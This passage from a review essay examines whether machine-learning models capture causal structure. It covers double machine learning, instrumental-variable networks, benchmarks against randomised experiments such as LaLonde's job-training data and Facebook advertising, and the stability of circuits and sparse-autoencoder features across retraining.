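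Binkyte and colleagues make the most ambitious case for organising the field around causality. They describe robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability as requirements that a model stay the same under different changes, such as a new hospital or a patient of a different age. These requirements conflict if a model has to meet them by suppressing every correlation involved. A causal graph shows which paths to block and which to keep. In their simulation of hospital readmissions, a model that used the graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge, trained on many environments, did better than that model in a hospital outside its training data.

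The simulation illustrates the argument well, but it gives the first model the correct graph, and finding that graph is the hard part. It also includes an arrow from the hospital to readmission, because hospitals have different policies. Invariant causal prediction does not allow this direct effect, which seems realistic. Binkyte and colleagues propose using causality to decide which invariances to demand, and they don't claim that invariance proves causality.

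*The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) lists several kinds of invariant relation that aren't causal. Some reflect symmetries, such as when a picture of a cow still shows a cow after it is shifted left. Others come from the measuring equipment, such as traces that one type of camera leaves in every dataset, or from periodic patterns. The most troublesome kind is stable confounding, which Binkyte and colleagues also warn about.

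Stable confounding can make even the cautious algorithm give a wrong answer. Suppose tutoring X has no effect on marks Y, so that X = Z + U + E and Y = U + W, where U is parental pressure, E includes the supply of tutors, and Z, U, E and W each have variance 1. The slope of marks on tutoring is 1/3. In a richer town, U is higher by 1 on average and the supply of tutors is higher by 2. Average tutoring is then 3 higher and average marks are 1 higher, which matches the slope. The relation between tutoring and marks passes the test, the empty set fails because average marks differ, and the algorithm reports that tutoring raises marks.

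The match between 1 and 2 is a coincidence here, but wealth tends to bring both pushier parents and more tutors. A small mismatch would also be hard to detect. Any number of similar rich and poor towns would support the same conclusion. Dittrich and Kinne recommend changing the suspected mechanism and the nuisance separately. For example, pupils in a town with more tutors but equally pushy parents would get more tutoring and the same marks.

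## Comparisons with randomised experiments

If the rich and poor towns had assigned tutoring by lottery, the false effect would have disappeared. Researchers can check a learned model against the result of such an experiment. This check works best for models whose builders name the causal part in advance and leave everything else to flexible learning.

### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, describe the best-known method of this kind. Let y be a pupil's mark, d the hours of tutoring and x everything the school has recorded about the pupil's background. The method assumes

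y = θd + g(x) + e

d = m(x) + v

where θ is the causal part. The functions g and m say how background affects marks and tutoring, and they may be complicated enough to need a random forest or a neural network. The leftover terms e and v average zero whatever the pupil's background, and e also averages zero whatever the hours of tutoring. Estimation takes four steps:

1. Split the pupils at random into two folds.
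2. In the first fold, train one model to predict y from x and another to predict d from x.
3. In the second fold, subtract the predictions from the actual marks and hours, and regress the leftover marks on the leftover hours. The slope estimates θ.
4. Swap the folds, repeat, and average the two slopes.

Suppose the school has surveyed the parents, so that x is parental pressure. In the running example, pupils with pressure x average x hours of tutoring and marks of 2x. Machine-learning methods often shrink their predictions to avoid fitting noise, so they might predict 0.9x and 1.8x instead. Subtracting these predictions and regressing the remaining marks on the remaining hours gives a slope of 2.02/2.01, or about 1.005, apart from sampling error. A simpler method would estimate only g, subtract it from marks and regress the result on the actual hours. If it also shrank g by a tenth, its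 slope would be 1.033. With 10,000 pupils the standard error is at most 0.007 for either method, so the simpler method's confidence interval would exclude the true effect of 1.

Double machine learning does better because x is unrelated to v and e. An error in one prediction can therefore bias the slope only by combining with an error in the other prediction or with itself. Two errors of 0.1 contribute about 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The bias becomes negligible beside the sampling error if both prediction errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a much slower rate than the usual 1/√n. Retraining on different pupils might alter thousands of settings inside the two prediction models but hardly change θ.

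The separate folds also prevent errors from memorisation, because the model for marks is never trained on the pupils whose marks it predicts. If it had memorised a tenth of each pupil's departure from the average for that background, the leftover marks would be a tenth too small and the slope would be 0.9 instead of 1.

None of this removes the bias in θ from an unmeasured confounder, which persists at every sample size, however good the predictions are. If the school hasn't surveyed the parents, the slope still converges to 1.333. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore interpret θ as a treatment effect only if nothing outside x affects both treatment and outcome. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, note that x can include text and images. Teachers' written reports might reveal something about the parents, and the more they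 revealed, the more they would reduce the bias.

### Networks inside structural models

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, proved that deep networks can predict accurately enough for this kind of estimation if the functions they learn are smooth enough. They applied the theory to a retailer's catalogue mailings, using data on about 300,000 consumers and 150 recorded characteristics.

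In a later paper, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2021), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, put the network inside an economic model. One of their examples is a lender that offers short-term loans at different interest rates. A standard model of whether a customer applies is

P(apply) = 1/(1 + exp(−α − βr))

where r is the interest rate and α and β are the same for everyone. Farrell and colleagues replace them with functions α(x) and β(x), which a network computes from the customer's characteristics. The network's last layer is the formula itself. The network can learn almost any pattern in how customers differ, but the interest rate can affect applications only through β(x).

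The lender can then calculate the response to a rate it never offered, or the most profitable rate for each customer. These answers depend on the shape of the formula, the data, and where the data came from, here a large advertising experiment. With ordinary lending records, β(x) would also include the influence of anything the lender knew about its customers but didn't record.

*Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) introduces Deep IV, a method for cases where the treatment is confounded but an instrument is available. In the paper's example, an airline wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. A conference unknown to the analyst raises both, so high prices seem to go with high sales. The instrument is the cost of fuel, which supposedly affects sales only through ticket prices.

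The first network learns the whole distribution of prices, F(p | x, z), for each combination of observed features x and fuel cost z. The second network, h(p, x), predicts sales at price p. Training chooses h to minimise

Σ [y − ∫ h(p, x) dF(p | x, z)]²

so the second network has to match sales on average over the prices that each fuel cost tends to produce. It needs the distribution, and not only the average price, because sales may respond to price along a curve.

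Both networks can be checked on data held out from training, and Hartford and colleagues use such checks to choose settings and prevent overfitting. But analysts still have to assume the exclusion restriction, which could fail if expensive fuel also leads some people to fly because driving costs more. A wrong answer may even have a lower held-out error than the right one. When the school's voucher adds 0.2 to marks directly, marks average 1.2Z and tutoring averages Z. A network that estimates 1.2 marks per hour of tutoring then has a held-out error 0.04 lower than one that estimates the true effect of 1.

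### Job training

In 1986 Robert LaLonde published a test of whether economists' usual methods could reproduce the results of an experiment. The National Supported Work programme had trained people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and drug addicts, for up to a year, and had chosen them at random from a pool of candidates. LaLonde kept the trained group but replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment might have done. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the study and reanalyses its data.

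| Comparison group for the 297 trained men | Size | Simple difference in 1978 earnings | After adjusting for all recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | 425 | $886 | $662 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | 2,490 | −$15,578 | −$1,228 |
| Current Population Survey | 15,922 | −$8,870 | −$805 |

The men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 to $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. Adjustment removed most of this difference, but the estimates still had the wrong sign, even with nearly 16,000 men for comparison. Tests of how well the equations fitted did little to identify the ones that agreed with the experiment. The experiment's estimate of $886 wasn't very precise either, with a standard error of $476.

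In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 trainees and raised the experimental estimate to $1,794. When they compared the trainees only with similar men in the surveys, their estimates came close to that figure. Their data became a standard benchmark for new methods.

Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods, including double machine learning, to these data. With the Current Population Survey, every estimate except the raw difference in means was positive, and several were close to $1,794. With the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When Imbens and Xu dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates were closer to each other, but not always to the experimental result. With the second survey, the estimates were then all negative,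 while the experimental benchmark for the same trimmed sample was $306, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance. On LaLonde's original sample of men, most modern estimates were also negative.

A placebo test suggests that the successes were partly luck. Imbens and Xu used the same methods to estimate the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect is zero, and the experimental data gave estimates close to zero, but all the methods that relied on the surveys gave large negative estimates. This removes a reason to trust the main estimates, though it doesn't prove they were biased, since they also adjusted for 1975 earnings.

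The estimates also matched less closely for trainees with particular backgrounds than on average. Across backgrounds, the estimated effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the data from the Current Population Survey. Imbens and Xu call the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's sample with this survey an outlier in how well it reproduces the experiment, and think it may have given researchers false confidence. One of their other examples does pass a placebo test, a study of Massachusetts lottery players with six years of earnings from before the prizes. Overall, they think modern methods can be highly credible when such tests support the assumptions. That seems right, although a placebo test can only detect confounders that also affected the earlier outcome.

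### Advertising

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used data on far more people and variables than LaLonde's study, which had few trainees and little information about them. It analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7.4 million users each, and 1,673 outcomes such as page views and purchases. The data had more than 5,000 features for each user, including age, interests, recent activity, earlier purchases and Facebook's own forecast of whether the user would respond to the ad.

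In each experiment, Facebook withheld the ad from a random control group. In the other group, typically only 77% of users saw it, because a user had to visit the site and the ad had to win an auction. Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared users in the other group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online, so the raw comparison is confounded.

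They tried to remove the confounding with double machine learning and with propensity-score matching, which compares users who had similar predicted chances of seeing the ad. They trained about 10,000 deep networks to do this. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of an outcome among those who saw it.

| Type of outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
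|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the experimental results for three-quarters of the outcomes. They were usually closer than the raw comparison, so the features were of some use. But they typically made ads look several times as effective as they were.

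The errors also varied too much for a simple correction. Among late outcomes with a true lift of around 4%, the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from −62% to 41%. Errors tended to be smaller in experiments with more users, though not in the very largest, and they were large in experiments of every size.

Gordon and colleagues blame missing variables more than the models. Facebook didn't record everything that determined each auction, and they doubt that storing it would be worth the cost. In support, they cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system that recorded the details of each auction. The resulting estimate closely matched an experiment.

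*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) gives good evidence that the experiments are not the problem. It compares the treatment and control groups in 3,204 experiments of the same type on 86 features each, and finds no sign that the groups differed by more than chance.

Companies can also use experiments as an input to the model. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the credit for a sale among the ads a shopper saw. It combines randomised trials with machine learning because trials give unbiased but noisy estimates, while models trained only on observational data are precise but may be biased.

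### Recent tests

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026), which compares double machine learning with randomised trials of workforce training programmes, is more encouraging. It rejects the hypothesis that the estimates are unbiased throughout, but finds the bias relatively small. The size of the bias matters more than the rejection, because a test with a large enough sample will reject even for a bias of a few dollars. The study also defines, before estimating the errors, how small they must be for the method to remain useful in evaluating policy. This makes its conclusion easier to check than a general claim that the estimates are close to the experimental results.

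Developers of causal foundation models instead train a network once on a huge variety of simulated datasets whose causal effects are known (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026). The network can then estimate an effect in a new dataset without further training. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith and colleagues report excellent results and great speed, but they also say that the usual assumption of no hidden confounders cannot be tested.

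*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on simulated data. It kept the simulated process and the true effect fixed and changed only which extra variables a model could see: the confounder, an instrument, a variable through which the treatment works, or indirect measurements of the confounder. No foundation model did best in every case. An ordinary prediction network combined with an explicit identification formula was competitive with the foundation models and beat several of them.

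Two of the tests by Jung and colleagues come very close to the proposal. In one, they changed the data-generating process without changing the effect, and measured how far each estimate moved. In the other, they changed the effect and measured whether the estimate followed. The foundation models failed these tests, with estimates that either moved when the effect hadn't changed or didn't track it when it had. Running both tests is important because a model that always output 1 would pass the first perfectly.

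Jung and colleagues also used data from three real randomised trials, including one of HIV drugs, to estimate the "effect" of treatment on something measured before treatment began. The right answer is zero, and which method came closest depended on the trial. This test can catch a model that finds effects where there are none, but it is little help in judging how a model handles hidden confounding, because treatment was randomised. Jung and colleagues' version of LaLonde's data has a similar limitation. It comes from a generator fitted to the real data on the assumption that the recorded variables are enough to control for confounding, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model would have passed LaLonde's own test.

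### From one setting to the next

When a model's estimate matches an experiment, its assumptions have passed a test in that setting, but they may still fail elsewhere. Suppose the variance of parental pressure is 1 in the original school and only 0.01 in another. In the low-variance school, the ordinary regression slope converges to 1.005, and a lottery with 10,000 pupils would be too small to distinguish this from the true effect. In the original school, the same regression gives 1.333. The comparison in the low-variance school was fair and its result was correct, but it gave no information about parents in the original school.

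A match can also come from errors that cancel, as the wide disagreement about individual trainees in LaLonde's data suggests. Comparing estimates for many subgroups makes this less likely. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes methods that automatically search for groups of patients where an observational study and a trial disagree. It also cites Fawkes and colleagues, who established fundamental limits on how far a trial can validate or refute observational findings.

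Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that no single test certifies anything, and that repeated success is still evidence. A method that had matched experiments in dozens of schools would deserve more trust in the next school than a method nobody had checked. How much more depends on how the researchers chose the schools. If they drew ten at random from those where the method might be used, and it succeeded in all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If it succeeded in sixty out of sixty, that upper limit would fall to about 5%.

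This calculation applies only if researchers report failures along with successes and fix the analysis before seeing the experimental answer. They can no longer fix it beforehand with LaLonde's data, because anyone developing a method can look up the experimental estimate of $1,794. The experiments must also be precise enough to reveal a bias that would change a decision, and they must come from settings that differ in what might cause confounding. Hundreds of experiments on one advertising platform share the same auctions and the same gaps in the records, so even if a method matched all of them, that would be weak evidence about hospitals or schools.

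A ministry that doubts whether a method will transfer can run its own small experiment. If a lottery made tutoring vary as much as tutoring does now, 100 pupils would give a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of 1 from one of 1.333. Detecting a bias of 0.03 equally well would take about 12,000 pupils.

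## Measurements on networks retrained with different data

A school can use a lottery to measure the effect of tutoring because it has already specified the quantity it wants to know. In most deep networks, nobody has specified the causal part in advance, so researchers have to find it in one network and then recognise it in another before they can test whether retraining on more data leaves it unchanged.

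### What counts as the same part

Suppose a small network predicts students' marks from tutoring and parental pressure. One hidden unit computes tutoring, another computes pressure, and the output adds them. If the two units swap places and keep their connections, every prediction stays the same. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the predictions unchanged. Requiring equal weights is therefore too strict a test of sameness, because two networks that had learned the same thing could fail it.

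Researchers can instead require the features of the two networks to be equal after alignment. They describe each unit by a list of numbers, such as its weights, then use a standard method called Hungarian matching to find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Hungarian matching returns a pairing even for two networks with nothing in common, so researchers also need a threshold for what counts as a match.

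Another option is to require units to have the same effect under intervention. While the network runs, researchers set a unit to a chosen value and measure how the output changes. Since a unit's scale is arbitrary, they should move each unit by the same number of its own standard deviations. This test can distinguish units that respond to the same inputs but are used differently by later layers.

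Such an intervention changes the network and not the school, so it shows what causes the predictions but not what causes the marks. A network that sees only tutoring and marks will learn the slope of 1.333. Raising its tutoring unit by one hour will raise the predicted mark by 1.333, and every retrained copy will give the same result.

### A direct test

Researchers could test the proposal like this:

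1. Draw several independent samples of n, 2n and 4n observations from one source, with the same mix of material in each. Train several networks on each sample, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. Align the parts of each pair of networks, and report the share of parts that have no good match.
3. Intervene on each matched part and record the effect on the output for a fixed set of inputs.
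4. Compare the differences between sample sizes with the differences between samples and seeds at the same size.

The share of parts without a match matters because the other steps use only the matched parts, which are likely to be the stable ones.

A finding of "no change" is weak evidence if it comes from too few networks. Suppose a part's effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across networks trained on the same amount of data. With ten independent networks at each size, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/10), or 0.022. A test at the 5% level would then miss a real change of 0.03 about three times in four. With a hundred networks at each size, the test would nearly always detect it, but few laboratories can afford to train a hundred large networks.

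None of the studies below carries out all four steps, though several carry out one or two.

### Underspecification

In the best-known work on seeds, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. To look for such cases, they retrained networks, changing only small details such as the seed, and then tested them on unusual inputs.

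One group was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Another was 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
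| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the objects in unusual settings. For BiT the figures were 6% and 25%. More data and a larger network seem to have reduced the disagreement, but the comparison can't separate their effects. It also favors BiT, because all 30 BiT copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the final stage of training.

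D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained the language model BERT five times, then trained each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The networks' agreement with human judgments was always between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 5 days and β = 0.15 with D = 20 days equally well. In the standard model, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. More thorough counts from the same early weeks barely help distinguish these cases, but counts from later weeks do, because by then the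 number of people who can still catch the disease has begun to shrink. Forecasters can also use separate measurements of D.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data themselves favour the wrong predictor, in which identically trained networks should all have the same defect. The school's slope is one of these cases, since training with 50 different seeds would give 1.333 every time. Disagreement between seeds is therefore good evidence that the data and the training objective do not determine a part of the network, but agreement is not evidence that the part is causal.

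### Circuits that keep their method and change their components

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on one task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in the Pythia family of language models. Each Pythia training run covers 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and has 154 published checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

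In one task, the model should complete "John and Mary went to a store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit for a task, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried signals from an altered sentence. The circuits consist largely of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

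In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helps to continue sequences such as years, lost that role near the end of training just as a third head took it up. Performance hardly changed. The method for the name task also stayed the same. Some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and the last group copies the name that remains. Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads in each role and found that they generally accounted for more than half of the effect at that step. This held throughout training once the circuit had formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

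Whether the circuit "stayed the same" depends on the definition. The individual heads did not keep the same roles, but the roles themselves and the order of the steps persisted. Anyone making a claim about causal parts would have to specify whether they mean the heads or the roles and the order of the steps.

The study varies the amount of data, since later checkpoints have seen more text. But each checkpoint continues from the one before, so a method could persist because the network had already learned it, and a network trained from scratch might not learn the same one. The tasks are also simple, and Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which have more possible methods. Even among these simple tasks, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably late in training.

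### Features that depend on the seed

Many researchers describe a network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature might respond to comparative adjectives and another to medical terms.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model, Llama 3 8B, and the same text, changing only the autoencoder's seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Anyone who retrains a language model and finds new features has to allow for this, because the features would have changed even if the model hadn't.

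Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Without retraining the networks, they found several different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several different algorithms that fitted the same network.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) come closer to the direct test in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* because they changed the amount of data. They trained autoencoders on activity from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Each feature has one set of weights that detects it and another that writes it back out, and Ghosh and colleagues matched the two sets separately. They counted a feature as shared if both matches gave the same partner and both cosine similarities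 exceeded 0.7. The table shows the results for the language model Gemma-2-2B and two types of autoencoder.

| Tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The autoencoders preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as they eventually would far earlier, often with only 5 million tokens. Most of their features still had no close counterpart in the largest run when their output had almost stopped changing. Having the same partner was weak evidence of having the same meaning. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the small run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

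The rising percentages may be misleading for two reasons. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in dictionaries with at least 16,000 entries. This would be unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the matches come from the shared start. They also say that they held the number of training steps fixed and used each piece of activity once, in batches of 2,048. Five million pieces would run out after about 2,400 batches, so the smaller runs may have had less training as well as less data.

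It is also unclear what percentage would count as success. If two full-sized runs with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, 29% would be close to the most we could expect. That experiment used a different model and a larger dictionary, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, an autoencoder trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The second assumption is an identification assumption, and more data can't make it true.

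Ghosh and colleagues summarise a more hopeful follow-up by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026). In it, the features that changed with the seed carried little information about the model's predictions and lay within small subspaces that recurred across seeds. This resembles the rotated latents of the disc pictures, where the plane is determined but the axes within it aren't. Researchers might therefore do better to compare subspaces than single features, although an intervention on a whole subspace is harder to interpret as a change in one cause.

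### What a larger sample adds

The direct test assumes that 4n observations contain much more information than n. For text this may be false. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that capable language models receive similar training signals from a document and its translation, whereas weak models treat them as unrelated. They approximate the effective number of documents as

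n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

where K is the number of distinct meanings in the source and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similarly the model treats two wordings of one meaning. If K is a million and ρ is 0.5, then 1, 2 and 4 million documents are worth about 0.67, 1 and 1.33 million. Quadrupling the sample only doubles the information. Since ρ rises with a model's ability, a stronger model gets less from the same additional text, and its parts might stay the same simply because they met little that was new.

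Kazdan and colleagues also compared 192 million web documents and found that near-duplicates were much more common in samples of more than about 10 million than the trend in smaller samples implied. Their training experiments are less direct because they used exact copies in place of paraphrases, which the models were too small to recognise.

A part can also stay the same over a wide range of sample sizes and then change abruptly. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how with a result from Bayesian statistics. When two kinds of solution compete, the one with the lower value of

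n × loss + λ log n

is preferred, where the loss is the average error per observation and λ measures complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.501 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.500 and λ = 20. The simple solution wins until n reaches about 117,000, and then the complex one takes over. A test with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 observations would find a stable structure and give no warning of the switch. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian inference prefers, so the formula is a guide to what can happen and not a forecast. Nor does the formula favour causes. In the school, the lower loss belongs to the slope of 1.333.

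More data can also do harm if it comes from a new source. Suppose 10% of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 50% at another, and each hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on its X-rays. The mark is useless for diagnosis within either hospital, but very useful in a pooled sample because it identifies the hospital. Training on both hospitals can therefore teach a network to detect the mark, which training on one would not encourage. The pooled network may then miss pneumonia at the first hospital and overdiagnose it at the second.

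Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays. In 43% of the settings, adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the group of patients on which the network did worst. Simply pooling the data can create a new correlation for the network to learn. Researchers can still use data from changed conditions, but they have to record where each observation came from and use that information, as invariance methods try to do.

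### Orbits without gravity

Other studies test whether a network has learned a mechanism that researchers already know, rather than whether its parts stay the same. Planetary motion is a convenient case. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also covers situations that Kepler's description doesn't.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two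 masses divided by the square of the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all wrong. Three of them contained a mass but no distance. When the same procedure started from the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

Networks trained on the board game Othello show why a model may predict well without learning the mechanism. When Vafa and colleagues further trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal next moves right. A network trained only to predict a legal move doesn't need to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves, so training it on more games of the same kind does little to make it tell them apart.

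One could object that a network may contain the right information but fail to use it after a little extra training. Other researchers have read the Othello board from such networks with probes, which are simple models that predict a known quantity from a network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues reply that a probe can succeed for several different descriptions of the board and can't show which one the network uses. Both points seem right, so their result is best read as evidence about what the network does with a new task.

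In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A probe could recover the positions only roughly from the released network, with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on different amounts of data in small experiments on a simple wave, and the error of the learned map fell by about 55% each time the data doubled. The error rose with the number of bins, so 16 times as many bins required about 25 times as much data to keep the error the same. At larger scales the improvement slowed.

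Training on more data did not make the network learn the force. After Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network learned the force better with two positions because two positions are enough to continue in a straight line, and the correction for the curve of the orbit is approximately the acceleration times the square of the time step.

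The networks that saw 100 positions made better predictions, so a researcher who chose by test error would have picked the ellipses. But the ellipses and the law of gravity differ under intervention. If something knocked the planet off course, its earlier positions would belong to the wrong ellipse, while the law of gravity would still apply. Liu and colleagues obtained the force by restricting the network to the immediate past, because they knew that this is enough in Newton's mechanics. Like an exclusion restriction, this restriction came from the analyst's knowledge, and training on another billion orbits might not have produced the same result.

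### More questions, and a known causal graph

More data can improve a model's answers about interventions when the data consist of such answers. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) generated artificial causal systems as computer programs, so that running a program gave the correct answer to any question about the system. Some questions were about what would happen under an intervention, and others were about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 5, 15, 45 or 135 questions of each type for each version of a system, and accuracy rose with each increase.

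After training on the largest set, the model answered 39% of questions about new systems correctly, up from 15% before training. On systems with medical vocabulary, which it had never trained on, it improved from 18% to 31%. This is progress in reasoning about causes, but the prompt always contained the full causal system. In the school example, that would mean giving the model the equations for tutoring, pressure and marks and asking it to work out the effect of a lottery. The school's main difficulty is that nobody has those equations. Astorga and colleagues did not check whether any parts inside the model stayed the same, and they say their results don't guarantee that it acquired fully invariant mechanisms.

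*Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) starts from a causal graph known to be correct. Its data come from the Causal Chamber, a laboratory device with lights, polarisers and sensors whose connections are known from its construction. The method predicts each variable from its direct causes, shuffles the prediction errors between observations, and uses the results to create additional artificial data. With 100 real observations, adding these data reduced the average error of a predictor built from decision trees, but the advantage shrank as the number of observations grew.

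Gajewski and colleagues had predicted this. They prove that, for linear systems with normal noise, the gain from knowing the graph is C/N, where N is the number of observations and C is a constant. A gain of 0.04 with 100 observations would be 0.0004 with 10,000. The experiment measured prediction under unchanged conditions, where an ordinary regression also converges to the best answer and knowing the graph only reduces the data needed to get there. The graph may remain just as useful for predicting what happens when someone turns a polariser. But as data accumulate, test error becomes a worse way to tell whether a model contains the right causal structure.

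The studies differ in what they changed:

| Study | What changed | Did the amount of data change? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues | Mainly the seed | Not within a group of copies | Behaviour on unusual inputs |
| Tigges and colleagues | Progress through one training run | Yes, together with training time | Circuits, using interventions |
| Paulo and Belrose | The autoencoder's seed | No | Features after alignment |
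| Ghosh and colleagues | The autoencoder's data | Yes, but not the language model's | Features after alignment; test scores, some of them from interventions |
| Vafa and colleagues | The new task and the type of network | No | Agreement with a known mechanism |
| Liu and colleagues | Data, number of bins and visible past | Yes, in some experiments | Quantities that a probe could read |
| Astorga and colleagues | Number and difficulty of training questions | Yes | Answers about interventions |
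| Gajewski and colleagues | Number of observations | Yes | Prediction error |

Ghosh and colleagues altered or switched off features in autoencoders trained on different amounts of data, but they scored each autoencoder as a whole and used the same language model throughout. Only Tigges and colleagues intervened on parts of a language model as its own training data grew, and they did not retrain it from scratch for each amount of data.

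### Whether large networks converge

A more optimistic view is that the instability comes from small models and crude tools. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one learns from images and another from text. They suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If networks with different designs and different data learn similar representations, a natural explanation is that those representations reflect the world itself.

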